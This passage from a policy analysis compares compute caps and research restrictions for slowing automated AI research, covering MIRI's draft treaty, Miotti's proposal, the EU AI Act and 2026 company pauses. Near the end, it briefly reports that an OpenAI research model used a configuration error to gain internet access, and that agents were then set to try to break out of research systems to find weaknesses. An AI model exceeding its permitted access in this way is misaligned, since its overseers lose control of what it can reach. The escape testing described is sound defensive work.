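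Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety, according to Globaia's summary of the assessment. In an estimate published in September, Anthropic said that during one sample week in July, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing used for AI research and about 12 percent of the computing used for research by AI itself. The Business Times reports that Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had classified work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Without an outside check, the public can't tell how much the figures depended on such choices.

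Resident evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period, could follow these decisions as they happened. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its employees'. McCandlish said in November that METR's assessment was separate from this plan. None of the resident evaluators appears to have published findings by then, so outsiders could not judge how well the arrangement worked.

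The evaluators' access also depended on the company's consent. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, public information on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but these descriptions do not substitute for inspections. The draft treaty's continuous chip monitoring was also still a proposal, and some of it depends on technology that the treaty's technical body would have to develop.

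## What each limit leaves open, and how proposals combine them

A limit that inspectors can verify may still fail if developers can make progress in ways it doesn't cover. A compute cap limits the computing a training run may use, but better methods get more out of that computing every year. Limiting research ability slows the arrival of better methods, though developers can still use more computing in their training runs.

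### Four cases over five years

Suppose that the largest training run grows fourfold a year when no law limits it. Human researchers raise algorithmic efficiency threefold a year, and AI systems double the pace of discovery, so each year brings two years of gains, or ninefold. Then

yearly growth in effective compute = c × g^m

where c is the growth in the size of runs (4), g is the efficiency gain from human research alone (3), and m is how many times faster AI makes discovery (2). A compute cap at the present size sets c to 1. A research-ability limit that is strict enough to cancel AI's contribution sets m to 1.

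| Case | Growth in the largest run, five years | Growth in efficiency, five years | Growth in effective compute, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,024-fold | 59,049-fold | About 60 million-fold |
| Compute cap only | None | 59,049-fold | About 59,000-fold |
| Research-ability limit only | 1,024-fold | 243-fold | About 249,000-fold |
| Both | None | 243-fold | 243-fold |

With these numbers, the cap slows growth more than the ability limit does, but different numbers could easily reverse the order. The cap is stronger only while c is larger than g^(m − 1), which here means while AI speeds up discovery less than about 2.3-fold. If AI tripled the pace of discovery, effective compute would grow 14 million-fold under the cap but only 249,000-fold under the ability limit. Slower growth in computing could do the same. If the largest run doubled each year, the ability limit alone would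 hold growth to about 7,800-fold, well below the cap's 59,000-fold.

The table also assumes that efficiency grows equally fast whether or not training runs get larger. If efficiency gains depend heavily on scale, the table understates how much the cap slows progress. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, the rate that the retraining experiments imply for small runs, the cap alone would allow only 58-fold growth in five years, and both limits together would allow less than 8-fold. But those experiments left out most gains from better data and post-training.

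However, m is unlikely to stay at 2, and a compute cap does not directly prevent it from rising. If m rose by one each year, from 2 to 6, effective compute under the cap would grow about 3.5 billion-fold.

A stricter cap delays progress longer, with or without the research-ability limit. If the maximum were one five-hundredth of today's largest training run, legal models would take 2.8 years to regain today's effective compute under the cap alone and 5.7 years under both limits. They would then surpass it, because people would still be finding better methods.

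### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, from November 2025, is also meant to stop human research. In the formula, a research restriction reduces g to 1. Adding a compute cap would keep the effective compute of the largest legal run constant if everyone complied.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues divides training runs into three tiers. Developers may do runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must first provide the training code, the estimated FLOP and supervised access to all the training data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The inspectors can demand copies of the model during training, and the agreement's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, although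 the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had released the parameters of many of them, so nobody could recall every copy. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits further post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which is meant to prevent large modifications.

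The research restriction covers new training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the computing power it needs. It also covers ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

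Inspectors would check monitored runs against a list of approved methods, which MIRI expects to be algorithms that predate the agreement. The list covers architectures, optimizers, data curation and post-training, but not prompting or other techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged. This check would therefore miss some gains from better use of existing models, even though the research ban also covers inference algorithms.

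Scher and colleagues give three reasons why a cap would not be enough without the research restriction. One is that the computing power needed for the same work would fall to a third each year, which shrinks the cluster that inspectors need to find. After three years, about 0.6 of an H100 could do what a cluster at the draft's limit of 16 could do at the start, so inspectors would have to watch individual computers.

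Algorithmic progress also sometimes jumps. One estimate is that the Transformer cut the computing needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator that lowers the cap on a schedule would have little warning of the next jump. Someone might also find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less computing, and then no FLOP threshold would help much.

### How the two restrictions support each other

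The research restriction also makes the FLOP threshold a better guide to what a model can do. If capability depends on algorithmic efficiency times training compute, and efficiency changes every year, a regulator can infer little from the size of a run without knowing which methods the developer used. If efficiency is frozen, two runs of the same size should produce roughly similar models, even if they are years apart.

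Forecasting would become easier for the same reason. Companies use a series of smaller models to predict how well a large one will do, but the prediction holds only if the methods and data quality stay the same. MIRI thinks regulators could perhaps make solid predictions once a halt had clearly stopped progress in both. Regulators would still have to work out what a given error rate in predicting text means for a model's real-world abilities.

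Data is a weak point in this argument. MIRI claims only that its rules would limit improvements in data "to some extent". If better data accounts for most past gains, as some evidence on pre-training suggests, models of the same size could still improve a good deal even if algorithms were frozen.

Capable automated researchers would make the research restriction harder to verify, because the draft relies on few people being able to do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview many of these people, keep track of where they work and reward whistleblowers. These measures don't work on software. If many people had a model that could do frontier research, anyone with a small cluster could run it, and there would be no employment records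 to check or researchers to interview.

Chip inspections would not fully replace the interviews. Scher and colleagues write that verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing model is not doing forbidden research. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough for this to matter much. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development. The draft agreement would let people keep using every model that existed when it began, so each year it is delayed leaves better automated researchers in legal use.

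### The bets behind the thresholds

MIRI describes both of its thresholds as gambles. It is betting that illegal research won't make training runs below 10^22 FLOP dangerous, and that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins.

A training cap of 10^24 FLOP becomes riskier the longer it is delayed. MIRI chose that threshold partly because it is a little below what some near-frontier models of 2025 needed, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, that fourfold margin disappears in about 15 months. MIRI expected the agreement to take one to two years to come into force, and it thought recent progress was faster than threefold. A model a little better than DeepSeek-R1 would not be a superintelligence, so the cap could still work, but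 the negotiators would have to recalculate the threshold when they signed.

Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement depends on AI continuing to need a lot of training compute. They say reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from inference, may be an early sign that this is changing. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

### Thresholds without a research ban

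Miotti (2023) proposed the same maximum of 10^24 FLOP two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which he has since revised. His treaty deals with efficiency gains by lowering the threshold instead of restricting research. Governments would acknowledge in the treaty that dangerous systems will need less computing over time, and would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Above a lower "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to follow safety rules, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper with the same 10^24 cap, similarly proposes that developers below the cap provide affirmative evidence of safety.

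If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, governments following Miotti's proposal would have to lower the compute cap to 10^21 FLOP, his original danger threshold, in a little over six years to keep the effective compute of legal training runs constant. If AI doubled the pace of discovery, they would have about three years, and efficiency could rise ninefold between yearly reviews.

In other ways Miotti's treaty is stricter. It prohibits owning or using a system above the maximum, not just training one, so read literally it would outlaw the 50 to 100 large models that MIRI would leave in use. It also bans human-level AI at any amount of computing. The treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so it would need a conversion rule.

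The European Union lets developers train models of any size, but a developer that exceeds its threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The EU belongs in the first row of the table of four cases.

| | MIRI's draft | Miotti's treaty | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a training run | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | None |
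| Lower threshold | 10^22: approval and monitoring | 10^21: safety rules | 10^25: extra duties |
| Larger models that already exist | Legal, with limited post-training | Illegal | Legal, with duties |
| Response to efficiency gains | Ban on research; adjustable thresholds | Yearly review of the threshold | The Commission can change the threshold |

A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would thus be illegal under both treaties and too small to trigger the European duties.

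### Objections to combining the limits

A combined agreement would have far greater downsides than a compute cap alone. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft gives up useful AI capabilities and would hurt industry and financial markets, and they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They argue that the research ban can be narrow, leaving existing models available and exempting research on applications. They expect negligible damage outside AI but concede that the ban may have to be fairly broad within it.

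That estimate of the damage seems optimistic. A better optimizer helps train medical models as well as general ones, and its inventor can't limit it to one kind. The ban on advances in making AI-related chips could affect even more technology, since some of the same manufacturing processes also produce smartphone chips.

Many people will object more strongly to the restrictions on ideas. Under the draft, governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Former AI researchers could be interviewed by foreign officials and have their employment monitored. In reply, Scher and colleagues cite precedents, including the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even outside government. They also point to 1975, when biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant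 DNA.

The nuclear precedent is fairly weak. American courts never settled whether such secrecy is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. Scher and colleagues also admit that a small project might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which makes it much harder to find than a nuclear programme.

Their better reply is that the alternatives to the ban would be worse. They argue that if research continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers to enforce a cap, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They also argue that a race to superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it, which would threaten freedom more than inspections would. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, or that it would be so powerful, has little reason to accept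 this tradeoff.

The last objection is that the United States and China will not agree. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and propose building up in stages, beginning with transparency. They think the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause.

Others think the United States could slow down without China's agreement, as long as it did not stop. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States could cap the computing used for research and development without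 losing its lead, because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China. ChinaTalk adds that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing needed for the last, so giving up a large share of its chips sets a company back less than one might expect. If training compute grows fourfold a year, halving it sets a company back six months.

These arguments support a moderate limit on research computing or on automated research, but not a national version of MIRI's draft, because a country that stopped both larger runs and new methods would have no way to stay ahead of anyone who continued.

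Some supporters of slowing AI would not combine the limits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes four options for American law, beginning with a temporary pause, and recommends only one of the middle two. The second option would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing to serving customers and at least 25 percent to published safety work. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, a third of the ceiling Larsen and Dean proposed for capabilities work.

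The alternative, a research-ability limit, could let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, such a model would have about a quarter of the newest model's time horizon. The lag would add a long delay to every cycle of the improvement loop, compared with Anthropic's 14 days, but research ability would still rise as each model became available.

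### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories. It warns that automated research could speed up AI development until people can no longer understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't request a pause, a compute cap or any other specific limit. Shengjia Zhao, a signatory, added that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make matters worse.

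OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the following months. It paused its biggest run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, as Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Outside testers later told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Rodriguez doubts that voluntary pauses can last, because a company that waits loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

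The September pause was broader because it covered internal inference, so it briefly stopped OpenAI's frontier models from doing research as well as from training further. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems, then repaired the weaknesses they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days.

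On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved pre-training of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the models' parameters better and improve their alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse, which restricts customers but not its own research.

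Neither company limited the size of a run. If effective compute would otherwise grow 36-fold a year, as in the first of the four cases, a complete stop of 11 days leaves a developer with about 10 percent less than it would have had, and one of six weeks with about a third less. Anthropic's delay is only a partial stop, because its researchers can keep improving methods before the run begins. Still, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin notes that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the advance in its Gemini model.

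Amodei's accompanying request to Congress combines research and capability rules for American companies with computing limits on China. The rules include the 60- to 90-day wait before a new model works on its successors, which he compares to a nuclear reactor's control rod, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. The computing limits would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. American developers could keep enlarging their training runs as long as their safety measures kept up. Amodei still calls a pause on AI development infeasible and undesirable. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that the risk assessments and audits would constrain companies enough, because a company could satisfy the wording of the law without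 changing its behaviour.

In October, more than two dozen researchers made the more drastic proposal that manufacturers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. This would halt such training for perhaps ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. People could still use existing models, and researchers could still invent training methods, but they would have few new chips to use them on. The training-capable chips already in data centres would remain a problem because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

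Governments had imposed neither kind of limit by the end of November. Nautilus reports that the United States and China have both refused to slow AI through regulation. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The White House accord that leading companies signed in September is voluntary. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes a mid-2026 Commerce Department order for Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, but the order did not restrict how Anthropic trained their successors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the three bills Amodei asked Congress to pass would tighten controls on chips and chip-making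 equipment.
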